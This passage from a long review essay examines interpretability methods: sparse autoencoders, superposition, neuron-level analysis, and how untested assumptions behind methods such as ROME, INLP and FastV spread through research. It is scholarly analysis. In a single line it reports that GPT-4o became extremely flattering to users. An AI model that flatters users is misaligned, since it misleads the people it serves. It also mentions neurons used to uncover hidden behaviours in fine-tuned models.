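To study a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to things that seem unrelated.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that seemed to explain how superposition happens. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread into several neurons in the next that mainly detected dogs. They took this as a way for the network to save neurons, since later layers could supposedly recover the car from the combination without a separate neuron for it.

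In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues developed the idea by training tiny networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active together, but when each feature was rarely active, they stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. These experiments showed that a network can use superposition, but not that large models do.

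A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose two neurons represent three features in these directions:

$$f_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_{\text{car}} = (0,\ 1), \qquad f_{\text{bread}} \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The first neuron is active for cats and for bread, and the second for cars and for bread, so both look polysemantic. An activation of (1, 1) could mean a cat and a car, each at strength 1, or bread at strength 1.41. Bread is the better guess if pictures rarely contain both a cat and a car, but if they often do, the two neurons cannot reliably represent all three features.

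The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a code in which different pairs of neurons stand for different concepts, and mentions a feature for "God" in a model with 512 neurons, which form 130,816 pairs. If a model uses such combinations, a list of what activates each neuron will not reveal the model's concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

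An SAE tries to recover the features from their combinations. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and it maps an activation vector $h$ to a list of feature strengths $z$ and then back to an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets many entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, which researchers treat as one feature. The standard training loss is

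$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the SAE rebuilds the activation accurately. The second adds up the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ determines how much this sum counts. Some newer SAEs instead limit the number of active features directly.

In the example, "cat and car" and "bread" both rebuild (1, 1) exactly, so the first term of the loss is the same for both. The strengths add up to 2 for the cat and the car but 1.41 for bread, so the loss is lower for bread. Bread is the wrong answer if the picture shows a cat in front of a car.

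Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the language model Gemma-2-2B that has 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the vectors it rebuilds. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the passages where a feature is active and ask it to describe the feature.

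The method became popular in 2023, when two groups used it on small transformers and found features for DNA sequences, legal terms and the like. Larger versions for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 followed. The interpretive claim is that these features are the ones the model uses, and the design assumption is that monitoring and control tools will work better with SAE features than with neurons or simpler directions. The training loss depends only on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, so training optimizes for neither property.

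Early SAEs also lost much of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaced a language model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because most papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. Loss becomes harder to reduce as a language model improves, so a small increase can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

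### Readable features in random networks

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, an SAE should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the normal models and of several randomised versions. Some had all their parameters randomised, while another kept the trained vectors for each token and randomised the rest.

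They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they marked tokens in a text and asked the language model which markings were correct for that feature. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so even the same word had a different vector each time.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier result that these scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

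Heap and colleagues suggest that the high scores may come from the text itself. Most words are rare, so the input already consists of many sparse features, and a random network may preserve this structure. An SAE can then learn a feature for a single word, and a language model can describe that feature accurately.

They did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. SAEs therefore pick up something that training has added, but the usual description scores don't measure it.

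### Features that nobody put there

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data so that they could compare SAE features with the true features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, as the superposition hypothesis describes. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

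When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to a strict limit on the number of active features for each input.

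Real features vary widely in how often they occur. With this variation added, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%. They recovered almost only the most common features. This could be a serious weakness for safety work, where a developer may be looking for a rare behaviour.

The right features are unknown in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that could not learn freely. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The constrained versions still came close to normal SAEs on the usual measures:

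| Measure | Constrained SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE of this kind can still learn a lot, because the limit on movement only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so a mixture of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times the feature meets the condition and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The high scores of these SAEs therefore do not prove that normal SAEs have learned nothing. They do mean, however, that a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's true features.

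### Probing with SAE features

An SAE could be useful even if its features are only approximately right. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 datasets with two classes each, such as headlines that had or had not appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the classes.

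They expected SAEs to help most when data were scarce or flawed, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They therefore tested four such conditions: very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

To make the test realistic, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better results on new data if SAE probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets but did not improve average performance. Validation scores would be misleading when labels were wrong or the test data had changed,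 so for those cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe gave no meaningful advantage with wrong labels and often did worse on changed data.

The features' descriptions helped explain some failures. One probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one described as responding to objects related to scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the feature for living rooms, the probe's area under the ROC curve on changed data rose by 0.024. SAEs also seemed useful for finding mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

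In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on SAE features generalised worse to new kinds of request than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues cite these results among the reasons for their own tests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and Kantamneni's, so the two are not fully independent.

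### Steering with SAE features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering a model towards a concept, for example making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. It tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

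A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the original instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulled it down, and a fluent answer that ignored the concept scored 0.

Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text, including text that used a related word in a different sense. SAEs again did worse, and one of the best methods was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, the same kind of direction that ITI uses for truthfulness.

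The other interpretability methods had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAEs relied on automatic descriptions that might be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced those descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the posts and matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas they report that AxBench had used one strength for all.

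This brought SAEs close to the LoRA reference, but not to prompting. Steering usually produced the labelled topic even when Jørgensen and Hansen selected features only by how well they matched the tags. This is some of the best evidence that SAE features are connected to a model's behaviour. It also means at least part of AxBench's negative result came from poor labels and settings.

The full procedure also discarded features unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best feature-tag matches. This procedure shows how well an SAE can steer towards topics it represents well. A developer who needs a particular concept may find no feature that represents it well, whereas a prompt or a LoRA can target any concept.

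Kantamneni and colleagues list three other positive results from 2024, each from a single application: removing bias from a classifier, finding undesirable features in a model that predicts human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. In the regular expressions study, SAEs did better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. SAEs may therefore be most useful when there are too few labelled examples to train a simpler method. However, Kantamneni and colleagues note that some of these studies had more carefully chosen baselines than others.

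### A second look at the car circuit

The tests so far concern sparse autoencoders, the proposed remedy. In October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay arguing that there had been little to remedy. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019.

If the network had stored the car in the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron should read that combination. Cammarata now reports that none does. The essay treats the pattern as ordinary generalisation. According to Cammarata, this was the only circuit of its kind in the original paper. Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other in print.

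Cammarata has a similar explanation for the neuron that responded to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron detected a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

InceptionV1 was also a poor model to generalise from. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which had seemed to support superposition. When Cammarata added later architectural improvements and kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata instead found that smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

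Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look polysemantic grew by branching. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence of branching than finding a similarity between its meanings afterwards, because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things.

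### Neurons in current language models

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. The MLP layers of many current models compute each activation by multiplying two quantities, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, and these two effects can have different meanings.

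In 2023, researchers reached much bleaker conclusions about neurons. According to Cammarata, raters in Anthropic's first large SAE study could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in a small model, so it scored 0 out of 14. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and criteria from the earlier work, so the difference in results does not measure how much neurons have changed.

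The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the number changes depending on how these weak activations are treated, and calls the audits preliminary.

Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench.

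*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more detailed evidence for the view of Cammarata, who is a coauthor. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

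This makes neurons more practical to study, because most of them can be ignored at any moment. It is not evidence that each neuron has one meaning, since a polysemantic neuron can also be inactive most of the time. Bushnaq's point about SAEs applies here too, because the model may have lost more ability than a reader would assume from a 2.9% rise in loss.

Tigges and colleagues therefore also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activity by these connections. Most neurons had a single function, or one far more important than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that usually concerns Colorado but occasionally tornadoes.

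AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the description. Few random passages mention Colorado, for example. AxBench's examples, which use related words with different meanings, would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

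### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier work paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what the neuron contributes. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

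They read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a vector inside the model would affect its later output and translates that effect into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. The count also depends on what qualifies as one concept, since "John" refers to two different people here. The J-lens is itself an interpretive heuristic. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in the text distorts it, and have developed a version that shows the intermediate steps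 of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks, where nobody has to decide what counts as one concept. They chose neurons using descriptions, example passages and the J-lens, without training anything new. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and revealed how some unlearning methods hide knowledge.

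When labels are available, a simple trained classifier is usually a better choice for detection than either neurons or SAEs. Neurons have the practical advantage that a developer doesn't have to train an SAE first.

### Objections to the return to neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied their method to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons went up:

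| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a larger model may use more neurons. But they limit the claim's practical value, because a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chooses one token could involve 286,000 neurons, even if the role of each is clear.

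The same study found that the original figure of 7.8% understated the share of active neurons that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

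The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, because each expert receives only certain kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

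testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Developers need interpretability most for behaviour they did not expect, so a description that works on familiar text may not help them. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

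Three well-known researchers, including Chris Potts of Stanford University and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, were sceptical of Cammarata's essay, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. He had co-written AxBench, so a researcher can evidently doubt SAEs without being committed to neurons. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. These reactions came before the results of Tigges and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap, which answer part of Potts's objection.

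Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This estimate and the 90% figure could both be right, because someone can identify the parts of a system without being able to explain its behavior. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

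### What remains in dispute

The residual stream could hold features in superposition even if every neuron represented a single feature. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons, and each one adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so their results neither support nor undermine the claims about neurons.

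The evidence is fairly strong that SAEs can score well on the standard measures without finding a model's own features, as both of these groups found in different ways. There is also fairly strong evidence that many neurons in current language models have functions that people or AI agents can describe, which few researchers expected in 2023. Three groups using different methods have now reported that neurons are a workable unit of study, although two of the neuron papers come from the same company and share an author.

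The two sides mainly disagree about how much follows from this. Cammarata believes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original examples. Cammarata knows the circuit well, but other researchers would need to repeat the analysis before this reading could replace the first one. It is also unclear whether neurons are better than SAE features for finding rare or unexpected behaviour, since neither side has compared the two on a broad set of such cases.

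Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons independently.

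## What the six cases share and where they differ

The table below lists the six cases. Linear probes have two rows because researchers used them both to delete concepts and to steer models. The date of the first direct test is the publication date of the first experiment designed to find out whether the heuristic was a good guide to the choice in that row.

| Heuristic and the choice it guided | Adopted | First direct test | Delay | What failed | Did the method survive? |
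|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: which layer to edit (ROME) | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | Design assumption | Yes, and new editing methods still use tracing |
| Localisation: which weights to change in unlearning | 2023 | 2024 | About 1 year | Design assumption, for some heuristics | Yes, but in dispute |
| Attention weights: which image tokens to keep (FastV) | 2024 | 2025 | About 1 year | Design assumption, on average | Yes, mainly at mild settings |
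| Saliency maps: which image regions a model should rely on (HINT, SCR) | 2019 | 2020 | About 1 year | Design assumption | The general approach did |
| Linear probes: which directions to delete (INLP) | 2020 | 2022 | About 2 years | Interpretive claim and design assumption, when properties are correlated | Its successor LEACE makes a narrower claim |
| Linear probes: which heads to steer (ITI) | 2023 | 2025 | About 2 years | Design assumption, if the edit is trained | Yes |
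| Superposition: SAE features instead of neurons or simpler directions | 2023 | 2025 | About 2 years | Design assumption, in most tests; interpretive claim in dispute | Yes, with less support |

The adoption date for unlearning is the date of the earliest dedicated methods listed in *SIMU*, and the adoption date for SAEs is the year they became popular. Most delays are differences between calendar years, so each of these could be wrong by almost a year in either direction. The sample also favours short delays, because an assumption that nobody has tested yet has no delay to record.

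Researchers tested the interpretive claims on no such schedule. They questioned whether attention measures importance in 2019, five years before FastV used it to discard image tokens. Cammarata re-examined the car circuit six years after the original paper. Nobody has refuted the claim that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact, although the tracing results can change with the wording of a prompt.

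Lin and Liu describe two similar sequences. In the first, a well-known 2023 paper identified a circuit in GPT-2 by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. A year later, other researchers showed that patching can produce the expected change through a direction that the behaviour does not normally depend on. In the second, researchers found in 2025, two years after the first large studies of SAEs, that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is hard to explain if both SAEs had found the model's own features.

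The cases differ most in what happened after the test. LEACE replaced INLP's broad aim with a narrow, provable guarantee. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Much less changed in knowledge editing, where *Moir*, published three and a half years after the first direct test, still uses causal tracing to justify its choice of layers.

### How the assumptions spread

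When a method works, people tend to believe the idea behind it. Meng and colleagues designed ROME partly to test their account of how models store facts. If they could insert a fact by changing a layer they had chosen by tracing, this would support the account. They described ROME as a tool for understanding storage, not a practical method for changing models on a large scale. MEMIT and other successors made the technique practical and kept using tracing to choose layers.

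Hase and colleagues cite 14 works that checked a localisation in the same way, by changing the model at the location it identified. They note that a successful check does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the same change would work elsewhere, or whether the chosen location is the best one.

Averages made this harder to notice, because averaged traces and averaged editing results peaked in similar layers even though a fact's own trace barely predicted where to edit it. Still, in the tests by Datta and colleagues, one fixed layer usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. Someone who needs a single layer for every fact can therefore reasonably use an average, but should average editing results rather than traces.

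Default settings pass an assumption on to people who may never examine it. *EasyEdit* (2023) describes a software library that implements many editing methods and supplies what it calls optimal settings for each. For Llama-2-7B, the library edits layer 5 with ROME and layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT, both on the basis of causal tracing. PMET, a later method, uses the same layers as MEMIT. *EasyEdit* cites the work of Hase and colleagues, which had appeared seven months earlier.

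*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) applied the library's MEMIT settings for Llama-2-7B, except the choice of layers, to Llama 3 and Mistral, because the models are similar in structure, size and number of layers. Citing the negative result on tracing, it tried sets of one to four early-to-middle layers and chose two for Mistral-7B and three for GPT-J, where MEMIT had originally used six. For GPT-J it kept the learning rate of 0.5, which nobody had yet given the researchers a reason to check. Ye and colleagues later identified that rate as a cause of unwanted side effects.

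Similar size is a poor reason to reuse one model's layer choice in another. In *Moir*, traces peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. Datta and colleagues likewise found that the best fixed layer varies systematically between models.

Layers chosen by causal tracing can still outperform a default choice. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers, a common default for editing methods that train a second network to produce the edit. In Gemma3, the traced layers scored higher on four of five measures. Three of the gains were below half a point, but the score on one test of generalisation rose from 70.90 to 75.01. The last three layers may have been a weak default, since ROME had also performed poorly when editing the last layer of GPT-J.

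Without a trivial baseline, an assumption can go untested even when researchers run many comparisons. HINT's designers compared gradients with attention weights, which helped them choose between two heuristics but could not show whether the method needed either. Only the later experiment with random image regions tested that. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls comparisons made only among interpretability methods "grading on a curve".

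Unlearning research has a similar problem. Boglioni and colleagues point out that judging one localisation method by another is circular, since it measures only whether the two methods agree. Researchers may be tempted to do this because nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a piece of knowledge.

Warnings can also fail to reach other research communities. The 2019 dispute over attention was among researchers trying to explain the predictions of small language classifiers, while H2O and FastV came from researchers trying to make large models faster. This separation can't fully explain why warnings go unheeded, because EasyEdit's designers cited the warning about causal tracing and still kept the layers.

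### How much other research builds on interpretability

These routes matter more if many researchers use interpretability findings. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured that use in natural language processing in *From Insights to Actions*. They defined interpretability and analysis broadly, as any work that aims to deepen understanding of how models behave or operate. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

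Most citations to interpretability papers came from other subfields. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them ideas for research, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. Only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work.

Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside interpretability to find out what researchers did with these ideas. The search engine Semantic Scholar had classified each paper as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Based on their titles and abstracts, more than a third of the 456 proposed new methods.

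An interpretive claim can become a design assumption at this point, so this could happen often. The count doesn't show how often it does, because many of these methods rely on something easier to check. For example, some methods for reducing bias cite an interpretability paper for its dataset of stereotypes.

The influence was weaker on the most successful work. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Respondents generally thought progress would have been slower without interpretability, but still possible. Respondents who worked in interpretability or read more of its papers gave it less credit than others did.

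Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, later cited the same study as evidence that the field's influence is mainly conceptual. The two readings are compatible because influential interpretability papers are cited mostly as background, while a smaller group of papers uses them to design something.

The study leaves out blog posts and the main machine learning conferences, where ROME and many other papers on model internals appeared. Of its respondents, 41% were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The results are therefore better evidence of influence within academic research than of effects on products.

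### What interpretability papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu examined the earlier step, where researchers turn a measurement into an interpretive claim. For example, switching off an attention head might change a model's answer. To conclude that the head normally produces the answer, a researcher must assume, among other things, that the intervention did not activate a different path through the network. Lin and Liu checked whether papers state such assumptions or treat the measured effect as sufficient evidence for the claim.

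One person coded ten papers, chosen from several areas of research on model internals, on four points: the kind of claim in the abstract, whether the main text states the assumptions behind it, whether the paper tests them, and whether it treats a performance measure as a substitute for them. No paper had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them at all. Three partly checked how sensitive the results were, and none had a full test that could have proved an assumption wrong.

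Five papers treated a measure such as effect size as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three did so in part. The two that did not were written mainly to show that such measures can fail.

A second audit, in which two coders independently reviewed 30 papers, again found none with a section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure for the assumptions, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements. Under the stricter count, all six papers on SAEs did so, but only two of the seven on activation patching, which includes causal tracing. Lin and Liu think that published demonstrations of misleading patching results have made patching researchers more careful. That would fit the history of attention, where warnings seem to have had the most effect close to where they appeared, but seven papers are too few to establish this explanation.

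The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of 30 was almost certain in advance. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

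The most informative result is probably that four of the ten papers in the first audit stated no assumptions in the main text. But the auditors picked this small sample deliberately, and they do not offer the result as an estimate for the whole field.

### Better foundations or better tests of use

Researchers disagree about how serious these weaknesses are. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that the field has produced methods faster than the definitions and tests needed to judge them. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major machine learning conferences. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 56% as claiming to test whether their explanations were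 faithful to the model. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22.

In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 53% considered ease of use or documentation when choosing a method, 47% considered popularity, and 29% considered whether rigorous research supported the method. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, but about three quarters of respondents found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The influence of ease of use and popularity fits the spread of default settings in knowledge editing, because a popular library makes a method both easy to use and more popular.

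Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the project began after a 2023 workshop on practical applications received surprisingly few papers on that topic. The argument applies mainly to methods that promise useful explanations and largely exempts research that studies model internals for scientific understanding. That exemption becomes harder to defend once someone uses the research to build an editing or unlearning tool.

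Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the objection that useful methods in deep learning often came before any theory of why they worked. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, whereas explainability has none. ROME and HINT complicate this reply because both made clear progress on benchmarks, and their good scores made their explanations more convincing than the evidence justified. A measure of progress can therefore expose a false assumption only if researchers also measure how well the method works without that assumption.

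Potts (2025) defends the field's practical record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts cites a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors find a leading image classifier. Potts also cites the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. This discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Orgad and colleagues also credit induction heads with influencing Mamba, a state space model.

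These examples are good evidence that studying a model can lead to a better design. Potts also counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, which makes the general claim easier to support. But the examples do not show that each design succeeded because the interpretation behind it was correct, just as ROME's scores did not show this for ROME.

Potts is less positive about safety, writing that the field still has no success story there. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part.

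Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by its usefulness. They consider a finding useful if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and those decisions bring benefits outside interpretability. They want researchers to compare the results with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.

Their examples show how testing whether a method is useful can miss a false assumption in its design. They cite ROME, INLP and ITI as useful work, and place ROME among the proposals that are both specific and well tested. They credit ROME to the view of MLP layers as memories that map keys to values, which ROME's formula does use, and do not mention tracing. But a reader who knows only that ROME proved useful in a test cannot tell which of the two ideas, the key-value view or tracing, contributed to its success.

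The more detailed criteria in the same paper would help to separate them. One is whether the identified component explains the behaviour better than alternatives do. Applying this criterion to ROME's choice of layer would have led to something like the experiment by Hase and colleagues.

### When a false assumption does harm

A false assumption can be nearly harmless if the method works. With ROME in GPT-J, almost any layer worked, so users lost little except the computing time spent on tracing. HINT's gain was also real, whatever the reason for it.

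The reply is less convincing when the method moves to a harder setting. Choosing a layer by tracing hurt performance on the WikiBio dataset, and FastV did much worse than random choice when it had to remove most of the image tokens. Such losses are hard to predict from tests in an easy setting, because almost any choice does well there. The explanation is especially risky in these cases because it gives people a reason to expect the method to keep working when conditions change.

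A false assumption can also waste effort even when the method still works. HINT used records of where people looked in pictures, but its gain turned out not to depend on them. MEMIT-LTI added elaborate constraints to MEMIT, although adjusting MEMIT's ordinary settings worked better on Llama-3.1-8B.

The harm is greatest when people need the assumption itself to be true. A company that deletes gender from a model's activations wants the model's decisions to stop depending on gender, but in one experiment INLP made a classifier depend more on the concept INLP was supposed to remove. A developer who believes that unlearning has removed dangerous knowledge may publish the model's weights, and anyone can then retrain the model. In the experiment on athletes, retraining recovered far more of the forgotten facts when causal tracing had guided the edit than when the edit targeted the lookup layers.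 The developer could not tell from a low score on questions about the forgotten material which of these models was safer to release.

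## Research practices that would expose untested assumptions earlier

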